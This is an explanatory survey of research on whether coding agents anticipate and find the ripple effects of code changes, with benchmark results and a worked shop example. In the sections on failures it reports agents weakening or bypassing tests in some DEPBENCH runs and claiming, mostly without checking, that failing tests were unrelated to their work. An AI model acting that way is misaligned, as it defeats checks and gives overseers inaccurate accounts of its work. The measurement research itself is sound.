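By the looser standard, katIA's F1 of 0.333 is higher than RIPPLE's 0.250, but the scores come from different sets of commits, with seeds chosen differently. Stengg and colleagues took RIPPLE's score from Yadavally and Nguyen's paper because some of the files needed to rerun the tool were missing.

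### From an issue to a list of files

Fattha and colleagues let agents explore. Their 105 issues came from Ansible (a tool that automates the management of computers), the Open Library website, and the qutebrowser web browser.

| What the model could use | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue text only | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.199 |
| The issue text only | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.362 |
| A Python session, with actions written as text | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.598 |
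| A Python session, with actions written as text | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.714 |
| A Python session, in an agent loop with tool calls | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.677 |
| The same loop with tools for searching and reading | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.695 |
| The same tools and helpers that each know one part of the project | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.664 |
| Codex | GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.751 |

Being able to explore the repository made by far the biggest difference. Without access to it, 36 percent of the paths that Haiku named were source files that didn't exist. With the search and reading tools, the share was 1 percent. The tools added little beyond access to the repository, because Haiku could write Python code that did the same job. The specialised helpers didn't improve the result.

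Haiku probably didn't just remember the fixes. Its training data end in July 2025, and 19 of the Ansible issues date from 2026. With the search and reading tools, Haiku had an F1 of 0.776 on those issues, higher than its overall score. They may have been easier, because they required fewer files on average and an AI model with access to the fixes wrote their descriptions. However, none of the descriptions named a changed source file.

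Codex found every required source file in about 50 of the 105 issues, including 29 of the 83 that required at least two. Haiku with the search and reading tools found the full set slightly more often, in about 51 issues, although its F1 was lower. Codex's F1 was higher partly because it named fewer wrong files. On the Ansible issues from 2020, for example, both found 64 percent of the files in the benchmark's own reference fixes, but Codex's precision was 0.76 and Haiku's was 0.63.

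The results for documentation varied between projects. On the 2020 Ansible issues, Codex found 73 percent of the code files but only 23 percent of the documentation files. On qutebrowser, it found 69 percent of the code files and 91 percent of the documentation files. But nine of qutebrowser's 11 documentation changes were to the same page, which the project generates from a file of settings definitions, so an agent can predict that the page will change whenever the settings do. Ansible's documentation consisted of guides and other prose spread over 15 files, which the issues didn't mention. The shop's documentation page is more like these guides.

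The fixes also created 185 new files, only ten of which were source files. The others were mostly tests and changelog fragments, which are short notes describing a change for the next release. Codex predicted the exact path of 30 percent of the new source files and 1 percent of the others. Requiring an exact path is strict, because an agent may realise that a fix needs a new test but name it differently. But the developers created about 1.7 such files per issue while Codex suggested about 0.4, so it would have missed most of them even if every suggestion had counted as correct.

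### Why 0.75 and 0.29 measure different things

An agent that starts from an issue must find both the seed and the impact set, and it gets credit for both. Suppose the shop's fix changes three files, containing `order_total`, the checkout page and the invoice code, and an agent names only the first. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. In a test that supplies the seed, that file would not count, so the agent's F1 would be 0 because it found neither of the other files.

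Files are also easier to predict than methods. When Yadavally and Nguyen scored the same RIPPLE predictions by file instead of by method, F1 rose from 0.25 to 0.55, because the tool often identified the right file but the wrong method inside it.

Finally, Fattha and colleagues added up the right and wrong files from all the issues before calculating F1, so an issue with ten files had more influence than an issue with one. The averages for RIPPLE and katIA instead give every commit the same weight.

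These differences don't all favour Codex, which had to work out where to begin while katIA received the developers' seeds. No fixed correction can therefore turn one score into the other. Fattha and colleagues' study does support comparing the same model with and without the repository, on the same issues.

### Finding the right code and recognising it

An agent can explore a codebase and still fail to understand what it finds. *ContextBench* (2026) tests which code agents read while working on a fix. Experienced developers marked the code that a person would need to see for each of 1,136 tasks in eight programming languages. The marked code differs from the impact set because it includes code that stays the same. Still, an agent that never sees the affected code will have trouble predicting that it must change.

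On a subset of 500 tasks, a simple agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved 72 percent of the marked files and 59 percent of the marked lines. Only 37 percent of the lines it retrieved were marked. It solved 53 percent of the tasks, more than the same agent did with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Devstral 2. Among five agents that all used GPT-5, the simplest had the highest F1 for files, which agrees with Fattha and colleagues' finding that extra structure adds little.

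All four models found some useful code that they then failed to use in the final fix. On *ContextBench*'s measure of this loss, GPT-5 scored 0.18, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.20, and the other two scored about 0.43. Qin and Xie saw a similar problem in 45 searches where they gave a GPT-5.5 agent the right files at the start. The agent didn't always choose those files for its final lists, which had an average F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.32 when it had to find the files itself.

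One way to help an agent recognise affected code is to add comments showing how the code it reads connects to other code. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CodeAnchor, a tool whose comments list, for example, every function that calls the one below the comment. An agent that opened `order_total` would see the names of its callers without searching for them. The team chose comments because agents in a pilot study had rarely used a separate tool for looking up calls.

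With these comments, Codex's top five guesses included every function that needed fixing in 2.2 percentage points more of the tasks. Codex also needed 1.6 fewer rounds of interaction, and its results varied about half as much between runs. The comments added about 10 percent to the text it had to read. Lin and colleagues conclude that the links make an agent's searches more consistent rather than making the agent more capable.

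The gain in accuracy may be small because Codex already did well. In a preliminary comparison, it found all the functions in 83 percent of 274 tasks without any comments. Most of the tasks may also have had few ripple effects to find. One of the two benchmarks that Lin and colleagues used was SWE-bench Verified, and only 14 percent of its tasks change more than one file, according to Fattha and colleagues. In large projects, the comments can also clutter search results, because a helper called by thousands of functions is named in thousands of comments. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend that comments in such projects list only a function's callers, not the functions it calls.

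### Do the low scores show that agents can't anticipate?

No coding agent took the tests that produced F1 scores of 0.25 and 0.29, so those scores don't prove that coding agents can't anticipate ripple effects. RIPPLE's model chose from summaries, and katIA's model saw the names of neighbouring code but not the code itself. GPT-5 could read the repository, but only through web pages. In Fattha and colleagues' results, access to the repository more than tripled Haiku's F1. Access might help less when a model already has the seed, because it doesn't have to find where the change begins.

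A model can also score low even when it sees what is affected. Sometimes it gives the wrong name or can't guess what the developers would call a method that didn't exist yet. In other cases, it may have described a different but equally good solution. But looser matching raised katIA's best F1 only to a third, and disagreement among the labellers explains little of the remaining shortfall.

The results may not apply to current models. RIPPLE's best result came from GPT-4o and katIA's from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model built for speed and low cost. A newer model won't necessarily do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored lowest of the three models that Stengg and colleagues tried with katIA. But GPT-5.4 Mini is also a small model, so its score is weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

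The tests may also make the problem look easier than it is. The three that start from a seed cover only bug fixes in Java production code, so they would have counted only two of the shop's eight follow-up changes. Codex's results on Ansible suggest that many systems would score lower on a test that covered documentation.

The low scores are good evidence that a model can't reliably predict an impact set from a seed, a bug report and a list of names, but weak evidence about a strong agent that can search the whole repository. Even when such an agent only had to identify files, which is easier, the best result still missed at least one source file in about half of the issues.

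As of early December 2026, no published test appears to have required one of the strongest models to list the impact set when given a seed and a full repository. The 58 edit2ripple samples in Qin and Xie's benchmark would be enough for a small test, but they ran their agents only on the benchmark's other tasks. On edit2ripple, they tested methods that rank files without exploring the repository, such as comparing vectors that a neural network computes from the texts.

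The best of these methods placed 71 percent of the affected files among its first 20 suggestions. Since the samples have only 1.7 affected files on average, a typical list of 20 contains at least 18 wrong files. A coding agent could open all 20 and decide which the edit affects. RIPPLE's model dropped about half of the correct files at that stage, but it had only summaries to read.

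## Finding affected code through failures

The tests in the previous section measured only anticipation, because the models had to name the affected code before editing it. A coding agent can also react, by making the seed change first and then using the resulting failures to find the rest of the affected code.

A reactive agent edits the code, runs the compiler or the tests, reads a failure and repairs it, repeating the cycle until nothing fails. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) reports that when several coding agents work together, test results are the type of feedback they use most from running code.

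In the shop, the agent makes `order_total` return cents and runs the tests. The test that expects 12.50 fails, so the agent changes the number to 1250. If the shop has no other relevant tests, everything now passes, and the agent stops with seven of the eight effects left. More tests would expose more of them. So would a different way of making the seed change, such as renaming the function `order_total_cents`:

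| What must follow | If the function keeps its name | If the agent renames it |
|---|---|---|
| Test that expects 12.50 | Fails | Fails |
| Checkout page and invoice code | Fail only if a test checks the amounts | Fail |
| Export template | Fails only if a test checks the exported amount | Usually fails when the export runs |
| Weak test | Passes | Fails until somebody updates the name |
| Free-shipping threshold | Causes a failure only if a test checks who pays postage | The same, but `shipping_rule` fails and leads to it |
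| Migration script | Causes a failure only if a test loads an old order | The same |
| Documentation page | No failure | No failure |

Renaming helps because all code that uses the old name stops working. A type checker, which looks for mismatches in code without running it, could then list the callers. But the agent still has to think about each of them. If it only replaces the name in the weak test, the test passes again and checks as little as before. Renaming also isn't always possible, for example if the shop's phone app requests the old name.

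### Why an agent might not need to anticipate

Agents have good reason to rely on failures. A compiler error is more reliable evidence than a predicted impact set, and most of the methods that katIA and RIPPLE predicted would be affected were wrong guesses. A reactive agent also doesn't have to read a long list of candidates, and if it overlooks a distant effect at first, it can still find it on the next run. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) recommends strong feedback loops to get predictable results from agents that change thousands of software components without direct supervision.

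If running the checks takes little time and compute, an agent could manage without anticipating the effects of its changes, as long as every change it misses causes a failure, each failure leads to the right repair, and the agent makes that repair. Experiments from 2026 give reasons to doubt all three conditions.

### When nothing fails

*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well agents find tests that need attention with and without a failure to guide them. Its benchmark, TEBench, has 314 tasks from ten open-source Java projects. Each task comes from a commit in which the developers changed both the program and its tests. The agent receives the new program with the old tests and must update the tests without editing the program.

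The benchmark sorts the developers' test changes into three kinds. A breaking test fails after the program changes. A stale test still passes, but the developers edited it. A missing test is one they added. About 70 percent of the tasks involve more than one kind.

The team ran Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode with six language models in seven combinations. It also built a simple tool that lists every test that calls changed code and whose file imports a changed class. The first three columns below average the seven combinations:

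| Kind of test | Agents' precision | Agents' recall | Agents' F1 | Simple tool's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Missing | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Stale | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

Overall F1 ranged from 0.457 to 0.494 across the seven combinations, so the choice of agent or model made little difference. The study dates from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

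One task comes from jsoup, a library for reading web pages. The developers had changed how jsoup indents its output, which made three tests fail. A fourth test, `unwrap`, still passed because it removes line breaks before comparing the output, so it couldn't detect the new indentation. Shang and colleagues examined three of the combinations closely. All three repaired the failing tests, but none edited `unwrap`. Codex also added a test, but it covered only one of the three situations in the developers' new test.

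According to its log, Codex first ran the tests for the changed class and found one failure. It found the other two, which were in a different package, only when it later ran the whole suite. It stopped once all the tests passed and covered enough of the changed code.

The loop probably handles breaking tests better than an F1 of 0.60 suggests. Shang and colleagues reran every test that the agent or the developers had changed. Judging by the scores, at most 3 percent of Codex's tasks with breaking tests ended with a failure. So most of the breaking tests that Codex didn't edit must have passed again, perhaps because Codex had repaired a helper function or a data file they use.

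Shang and colleagues conclude that the same loop can't deal with stale tests. But the agents found 42 percent of them, so they weren't relying on failures alone. The agents' instructions warned that passing tests were not enough and suggested measuring how much of the changed code the tests ran. The agents also edited many tests that the developers had left alone, changing 3.6 test methods on average when the developers had changed only one, so they must have caught some stale tests by luck.

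The simple tool found more of the stale tests than the agents, but it produced over 39,000 false positives, or about 125 per task. Shang and colleagues suggest combining this kind of search with a language model's judgement. An agent could probably read 125 tests, but the experiment didn't test this.

The developers' edits serve as the answer key, so some of the stale tests that agents missed may not have needed a change. However, Shang and colleagues did remove commits in which the test edits had no measurable effect.

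### When a failure leads to the wrong repair

Most programs use libraries written by other people, called dependencies. When a project upgrades one, the seed change may be only a new version number in a settings file, while the effects appear wherever the program uses the library. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, built a benchmark called DEPBENCH from 203 such upgrades. In each, a bot had proposed the new version and developers then had to repair the program. The team ran four versions of every project to confirm that the upgrade caused the failure:

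- The original project passed its checks.
- The upgraded project without the repair failed the developers' updated tests.
- The upgraded project with the repair passed them.
- The original project with the repair but without the upgrade failed them.

The agents received the original project and an instruction to upgrade, but not the updated tests. They could build the program, run the old tests and read the library's documentation. The best combination of agent and model, GitHub's Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades. Codex with the same model completed 99. There were 65 upgrades that none of the ten combinations completed. Copilot ran a build or tests in 169 of its 203 runs, but consulted documentation about the upgrade in only 18.

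Two language models labelled the 1,262 failed runs, and a third settled their disagreements. A run could have several labels. The agent had updated only some of the affected code in 36.5 percent of the runs. Its repair ran but behaved wrongly in 31.5 percent, and it had misidentified the cause of the problem in 28.6 percent. These shares are rough because the first two models agreed only moderately.

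One upgrade in the database ArcadeDB involved Gremlin, a language for querying networks of data. In the old version, adding one to the largest number that fits in a standard 64-bit integer returned a result. In the new version, it causes an error. One of ArcadeDB's tests checked for a result, so it would fail after the upgrade. Codex and Copilot both added code that preserved the old behaviour, although the developers had accepted the new behaviour and changed the outdated test.

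In another upgrade, a library for working with GitLab, a code-hosting site, changed its ID numbers from `int` to the larger type `int64`. Codex and Copilot updated part of the program, then converted the numbers back to `int` in a helper function. The hidden tests required `int64` throughout, so both runs failed. Luo and colleagues present this as an incomplete repair, but the library's migration guide, which they quote, allows converting the numbers back to `int`, so the agents may have chosen a different acceptable design.

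An agent can also fix only the code that failed and leave the same problem elsewhere, as Claude Code did in the case mentioned earlier from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* The module used names such as `xrange`, which exists in Python 2 but not in Python 3. The developer defined the missing name once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the uses inside the one function its task exercised.

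Luo and colleagues then gave the agents a page of written instructions, called DepUpgrader, to read the migration guide for the right version, search the whole project for old names, and search again after editing. These steps help an agent find some of the affected code before a failure reveals it. With the instructions, Copilot completed 115 upgrades, up from 100, and Codex completed 105, up from 99. Codex's gain of six could be chance, because the team had run each upgrade only once without the instructions.

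The checks in DEPBENCH could also be slow. For 101 of the 203 upgrades, Luo and colleagues gave the checks a time limit of 15 to 70 minutes. Passing the checks may not be enough to show that an upgrade works. They cite a September 2026 report from Spotify about an automated upgrade that passed the company's existing checks, then failed after deployment and affected users.

### When an agent doesn't act on a failure

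Agents sometimes decide that a failure is unrelated to their changes. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend the same program in several stages, 367 stages ended with a failing test. In 321 of them, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. It had run the test on the starting code to confirm this in only 23 of the 321. Some of the other 298 claims may have been correct, but the agents had no direct evidence for them.

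An agent can also make a failure disappear without fixing the code. In 71 of the failed DEPBENCH runs, or about 6 percent, the agent weakened or bypassed the tests.

Agents may not need test results, even when they take them seriously. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) studied agents that repair bugs and found that they completed most repairs in a single edit. When the agents were free to run code, Claude Code changed the program after a test run in 67.5 percent of cases and Codex in 31 percent. These repairs may have had few ripple effects, so they are weak evidence about changes like the shop's.

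More precise feedback can help. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), the rate at which agents repaired violations of a project's architecture rules rose by 43 to 48 percentage points when a commercial checker reported where the violations were. The shop could similarly add a check that compares the units of the total and the threshold, but somebody has to anticipate the problem to write the check. Asking the agent to review its own work is a poor substitute, because agents that reviewed a change without any defect usually edited it anyway.

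### CodePlan: a list that grows with each edit

An agent can also anticipate in small steps, by working out after every edit what that edit may have affected. Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues (2023), in *CodePlan*, built an early tool of this kind with GPT-4. It keeps a worklist, which is a list of places to visit that grows as the work proceeds:

1. CodePlan puts the seed changes on the list.
2. It takes one place from the list and shows the model that code, related code, and the earlier edits that made the visit necessary.
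3. The model edits the code or answers that no change is needed.
4. CodePlan compares the old and new code to see what kind of change the model made.
5. It looks up which other code that kind of change may affect and adds it to the list.
6. When the list is empty, CodePlan runs a compiler or type checker and treats any errors as new seeds.

The rules in step 5 depend on the edit. If a method's signature (its name, inputs or result type) changes, CodePlan adds the method's callers and any more general or specialised versions of it. If a field changes, CodePlan adds the code that uses the field and the constructors that set it up. When only the body of a method changes, CodePlan adds the callers only if the edit affects something they can access.

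This resembles the search with JRipples, except that a language model makes the developer's decisions. In the shop example, `shipping_rule`, the two callers and both tests would join the list. `handle_request` would join only if the edit to the checkout page affected something `handle_request` uses, so the list wouldn't spread to the password check as the call-graph closure did.

The team compared CodePlan with a reactive method that used the same model and the same kind of context, but chose each next place from the errors of a compiler or type checker. Three tasks were migrations of C# programs to a new library, and three were smaller changes to Python programs. A block is a piece of code such as a method or class, and the counts include the seeds:

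| Task | Blocks the developers changed | Missed by CodePlan | Missed by following errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# 1 | 151 | 0 | 69 |
| C# 2 | 438 | 0 | 101 |
| C# 3 | 58 | 0 | 6 |
| Python 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Python 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Python 3 | 11 | 0 | 10 |

CodePlan produced a valid result for five of the six programs, while the reactive method produced none. In the second Python task, the seed gave a function an additional input with a default value. Existing calls remained valid, so the type checker reported no errors, but the developers had updated those calls. In the third task, a function began to require another entry in the data passed to it. Calls without that entry would crash, but the type checker didn't detect the problem.

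Errors can also point an agent to the wrong code. If the seed changes a specialised version of a method so that it no longer matches the general version, the compiler reports the error at the specialised version, where the seed is. An agent that only tries to remove the error may undo the change it was asked to make.

The reactive method ran no tests, which makes the comparison less relevant to current agents. A test that called the function in the third Python task would probably have crashed and revealed the missing entry. The comparison also covered only six programs, which is a small sample. Bairi and colleagues acknowledge that CodePlan can't edit settings files and misses many links that exist only while a program runs. It would therefore miss the export template, and it could correct the threshold only by changing `shipping_rule`.

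The team also ran the first C# task again without showing the model the related code or the earlier edits. After three rounds, the model had left 30 of the 151 blocks unchanged and edited 54 that needed no change. In one case, it didn't update a call because it hadn't been shown that the function's inputs had changed. An agent that reaches `shipping_rule` has the same problem, whatever its model, if it has lost track of the switch to cents.

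### StateHarness: change it or record why not

On a long task, an agent may notice an affected caller, put it off, and forget it. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name, built around Claude Code, that keeps written records of such unfinished work. When the agent changes a function's signature, deletes a source file, or changes or removes definitions by replacing a whole file, the system searches the project and returns source files, tests and documentation that the edit might affect.

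The agent inspects these candidates and records which are related and what work remains. Before finishing, it is supposed to either make the necessary change to each related one or record why none is needed, so a reviewer can check its reasoning even where it changed nothing. But StateHarness doesn't enforce this rule. In one task, the agent recorded that its program fell short of a target and stopped without trying again.

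Zou and colleagues tested the system with Claude Sonnet 5 on three benchmarks. In RefactorBench, the agent changes a program's structure, and separate checks test whether it updated related code and documentation. LHTB contains long software tasks, and the team used five of them. ChainSWE contains series of related bugs.

| Measure | Claude Code alone | With StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench: whole series of changes completed | 29.4% | 35.3% |
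| RefactorBench: requested changes correct | 94.6% | 95.9% |
| RefactorBench: imports updated | 82.7% | 94.4% |
| RefactorBench: documentation updated | 90.9% | 100% |
| RefactorBench: calls updated | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| LHTB: average score | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE: bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE: tests that passed before and now fail | 16 | 23 |

The gains on RefactorBench are mostly in the follow-up work, which the system is meant to improve. The rise in completed series is less impressive than it looks, since 29.4 and 35.3 percent match an increase from five to six out of 17. Results for calls didn't improve, even though the system searches for callers. Runs on RefactorBench also took 38 percent longer on average.

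StateHarness also reminds the agent to run tests and update its notes, and it can start a second model to check for overlooked information. Zou and colleagues tested only the complete system, so the gains may not have come from the search for affected files. In one ChainSWE example, additional testing led to the better result. With and without StateHarness, Claude Code first made a broad repair to sqlglot, a tool that translates database queries. Without StateHarness, it stopped when the tests for that bug passed, leaving ten failures in other tests. With StateHarness, it ran more tests, saw one fail, and replaced the repair with a narrower one. Over the whole benchmark, however, Claude Code broke more tests with StateHarness than without it.

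Edits inside a function body normally don't trigger the search, so it could miss the shop's change, since `order_total` can start returning cents while keeping the same name and inputs. Renaming the function would trigger the search, which might find the documentation page because it looks for old names in text as well as code. But it would still be unlikely to find the threshold, because the settings file doesn't mention the function by its old or new name.

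## Measuring completeness apart from correctness

If an agent switches `order_total` to cents but leaves the free-shipping threshold at 50, the change can still pass every test in the shop's suite, and a benchmark that only runs those tests would count it as a success. Adding a test for postage would expose the threshold, but no test of the program's behaviour would expose the outdated documentation page, because the program never reads it. Researchers therefore have to measure completeness separately to find out whether agents handle ripple effects.

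*SWE-Shift* (2026) is a benchmark in which the code or the requirements change while an agent is working. In one case, an agent was fixing a problem in Django, a Python web framework, when a collaborator added an interface for other code to use. The agent used the interface at first, then deleted it while working on the fix. All 39 of the task's original tests passed, and only a separate check for the collaborator's work failed.

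Tests catch some omissions. In the dependency upgrades that Luo and colleagues studied, hidden tests often failed because an agent had replaced one removed name but overlooked a wrapper, a second call, or a mock (a stand-in that tests use in place of a real component). The tests caught these leftovers because the library no longer supported the old name. If the old version still works, leaving it in place doesn't make a test fail.

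### Why the untouched repository passes

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 tasks, and in each the old version still works. Each task is a behaviour-preserving migration, which means moving a whole project to another language, framework, platform or build tool without changing what it does. One task is to rewrite the C compression library zlib in Java.

Hong and colleagues' argument takes three steps:

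1. The migrated program must behave like the original, so the researchers run the original and record its results as the expected answers.
2. The original therefore passes every test, whichever tests the researchers choose.
3. An agent that returns the repository untouched gets a perfect score without doing any of the work.

Adding tests can catch more damage, but it doesn't help detect when an agent has changed nothing, because the original code passes the new tests too. Bug fixes don't have this problem, since at least one test fails before the fix and passes afterwards.

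The same argument applies to partly finished work. Suppose the shop replaces the library it uses to calculate prices, without changing any price. If the agent forgets to update the invoice code, that code keeps using the old library, the invoices are still correct, and every test passes. The shop might not notice until it removes the old library.

A programmer could write a test that fails if any file still mentions the old library. This would work, but the test would be a small audit, because it would inspect the code rather than the program's behaviour.

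### An audit, fixed checks and six verifiers

Hong and colleagues score each submission in three stages:

1. **Migration Audit.** A language model reads the old and new code and answers questions such as whether the build still compiles any C. It judges each criterion three times, and the majority decides. It must cite evidence for every failure.
2. **Behavioural Tests.** The team compares the new program with recorded results from the original. The 20 tasks have 130,118 of these fixed checks in total.
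3. **Agentic Verification.** Six coding agents each get both versions and one hour to find a difference in behaviour. Five search an assigned area, and the sixth can search anywhere. A difference counts only if the agent supplies a test that passes on the original and repeatedly fails on the new version.

The score for one submission is:

score = A × B × (0.4 + 0.6 × s/6)

A is 1 if the submission meets every audit criterion and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if it passes every fixed check and 0 otherwise. The last term, s, is the number of verifiers that found no difference. If a submission passes the first two stages and four of the six verifiers find no difference, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 4/6 = 0.8. A single wrong answer among thousands of fixed checks reduces the score to zero. Hong and colleagues justify this by noting that other programs may depend on exactly that behaviour.

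The team ran eight models at various effort settings, 26 combinations in all. Each combination attempted every task once, for 520 runs. The first two stages divide the runs as follows:

| | Passed all fixed checks | Failed at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 88 | 252 | 340 |
| Failed the audit | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| Total | 118 | 402 | 520 |

A quarter of the 118 runs that passed the test suite had not completed the migration by the audit's standard, and most of the 340 that passed the audit had broken something. Only 88 runs passed both, and 28 of those also passed all six verifiers. Claude Opus 5, the best model, had five of its 20 submissions accepted at its best setting and scored 47 out of 100. Thirteen of the 20 tasks had no accepted solution from any run.

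Some of the 30 runs that passed every check without migrating still changed the repository. Five come from a task to rewrite cmark, a C library for formatting text, in Rust. The agents did write Rust and remove the C, but they copied the original's design statement by statement, including its manual memory management. The audit rejected these runs because Rust's main advantage is safer memory handling, though a team that only wanted to remove the C might have accepted them.

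### How reliable the audit and the verifiers are

Two software engineering researchers checked the audit by judging 156 runs from six of the tasks. They agreed with the language model on 140 runs, or 89.7 percent, and the model was stricter in 14 of the 16 disagreements. In those six tasks, 15 runs passed every fixed check but failed the audit. The researchers judged two of the 15 to be genuine migrations.

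Each researcher judged three of the tasks, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would agree. The researchers used the same criteria as the model, so their agreement with the model is good evidence that it applies the criteria as a person would, but not that the criteria are the right ones.

The verifiers found problems that the fixed checks had missed. In one task, agents rewrote go-yaml, a Go library for reading settings files, in Zig. The original accepts a comma before fractions of a second, so it reads `2001-12-14T21:59:43,10Z` as a time. The Zig version read it as ordinary text. One of Go's built-in functions handles the comma, so an agent could translate all of the library's own code and still lose this behaviour.

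The number of submissions that survive depends on which verifiers search for differences. The two verifiers that used Claude Opus 5 found a difference in 55.7 and 53.4 percent of the 88 submissions, while the other four found one in 22 to 26 percent. Without the two Opus 5 verifiers, 46 submissions would have survived instead of 28. A submission survives when these six agents find no difference in an hour, which does not prove that the two programs behave alike.

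The benchmark dates from August 2026, before the newest models. Later results are available from a different test, Vals AI's *Code Migration*, which includes rewriting old COBOL programs in Java. GPT-6 Astra scored 67.7 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 57.5, so at least one newer model is better at this kind of work. But the test measures how faithfully the new program reproduces the old one's behaviour, so the gain is evidence of better correctness and doesn't show whether newer models leave less of the old code behind.

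### Refactorings that stop halfway

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, so it raises the same problem on a smaller scale. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) scored 70 refactoring tasks with tests and a checklist, which includes whether the agent removed old functions and unused imports. Using the same simple agent, every model would have passed 60 to 80 percent of the tasks on the tests alone, but the best model passed 39 percent when the checklist also counted.

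One task involved k6, a tool that tests how websites cope with heavy traffic. The agent had to replace two methods with a new one and delete what was no longer needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left both old ones in place. Its solution also failed a test, but that was because the new method repeated work instead of storing the result. If Sonnet had avoided that mistake, only the checklist would have shown that the old methods were still there.

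Even this checklist doesn't require full completeness, because an agent can fail the documentation items and still complete the task. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* leaderboard page reports that most models do poorly on those items. In a later result on the page, Claude Fable 5 passed 54.8 percent of the tasks in Claude Code, compared with 48.6 percent for the earlier leader, Claude Opus 4.7, in the same agent. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly seven points, so the improvement could be chance.

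*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger refactorings. Its 170 tasks come from real commits in seven programming languages, and the developers changed an average of 11.5 source files per task. In one task, NASA's developers edited 244 files of flight software, including tests, to replace a shared file of definitions. GPT-5.2 had the best result, 41.2 percent.

Shi and colleagues also compared how many files were changed by the developers and by two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. About 90 percent of the developers' changes involved 20 files or fewer, compared with about ten or fewer for the agents. They conclude that the most common failure is incomplete refactoring, in which an agent edits the central files correctly but leaves distant callers, settings or documentation unchanged.

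A lower file count doesn't prove that an agent missed something, since it may have chosen a design that needs fewer edits. But experts had rewritten every task description to specify the components that should change, which leaves less room for other designs. It is therefore plausible that these two models, which are older than the ones in Hong and colleagues' benchmark, missed necessary changes.

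### How often a refactoring breaks its callers

*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, October 2026) looked for damage that refactoring a file caused elsewhere in the repository. It covered 150 files from 15 Java projects. Each of five models refactored every file twice, once from a single prompt and once in a workflow with separate planning and checking steps. The models had information on which other files called the code and instructions to preserve everything those callers used.

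Of 1,455 usable results, 106 (7.3 percent) appeared to break at least one caller. About a third of the files had no detected callers, so their results could not count as breaking one. Among files with callers, the rate was probably closer to 11 percent. The difference between the single prompt and the longer workflow was small enough to be due to chance.

The team also used warning rules that flagged, for example, a changed method signature or five or more changes to a file's dependencies. These rules marked 93.8 percent of the results as high risk. Conclusive test results were available for only 65 refactorings, and 60 of those passed, including 50 that the rules had marked as high risk. Passing tests don't prove the refactorings were safe, but a warning that applies to nearly every change can't help a reviewer decide which ones to inspect.

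The 7.3 percent is uncertain as well. Waseem and colleagues searched for text patterns and did not compile the programs, so they may have missed some broken callers and reported others that were not broken. Each model could return only the one file, so it could not update the callers. The study therefore measures how often refactoring one file creates work elsewhere, but not how often a coding agent with access to the whole repository would leave that work undone.

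### When the tests are wrong

Many results for coding agents come from SWE-bench Verified, whose hidden tests also have faults. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the audited tasks. This rate doesn't apply to all 500 because OpenAI selected difficult tasks, but the faulty tasks it found make up about 16 percent of the benchmark.

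In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected solutions that worked. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention. An agent could make every necessary change and still fail because it gave its function another name.

In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide because they checked for work the task didn't request. For example, the developers of sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems in one pull request. The tests cover all three, but the task describes only one, so an agent that fixes everything in the description still fails.

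OpenAI also got three models from different companies to reproduce details of the developers' fixes from memory. This is a problem for any measure that compares an agent's edits with the developers' commit, because a model that remembers the commit can edit all the right places without working out what the change affects.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it also. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. For 9.4 percent of the tasks, engineers reported that the main fault was tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The AI agents in the audit reported this as the main fault for only 4.1 percent.

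A test-based score can therefore be too low, because narrow and wide tests fail agents that finished the requested work, or too high, because tests with low coverage pass agents that didn't. These errors may partly cancel out in an average, but nobody can tell from it how many changes were complete.

### Five measures of completeness

Researchers can measure completeness in at least five ways, and each needs different information:

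| Measure | What the researcher needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | A list of everything that must change | Anything absent from the list |
| All-or-nothing success | The same list, or a set of conditions | The difference between one omission and twenty |
| Audit for remnants | A description of what must disappear | New files that nobody created |
| Planted sites | Places added to the repository in advance | Real places that are harder to find |
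| Counterexample search | Two working versions and agents to compare them | Documentation and other text that the program doesn't use |

An audit doesn't always require a language model. *CodeTaste* (2026), a refactoring benchmark with 100 tasks, uses rules that software can check. A reductive rule describes a pattern that must disappear, so it must match something before the refactoring and nothing afterwards. An additive rule describes a pattern that must appear.

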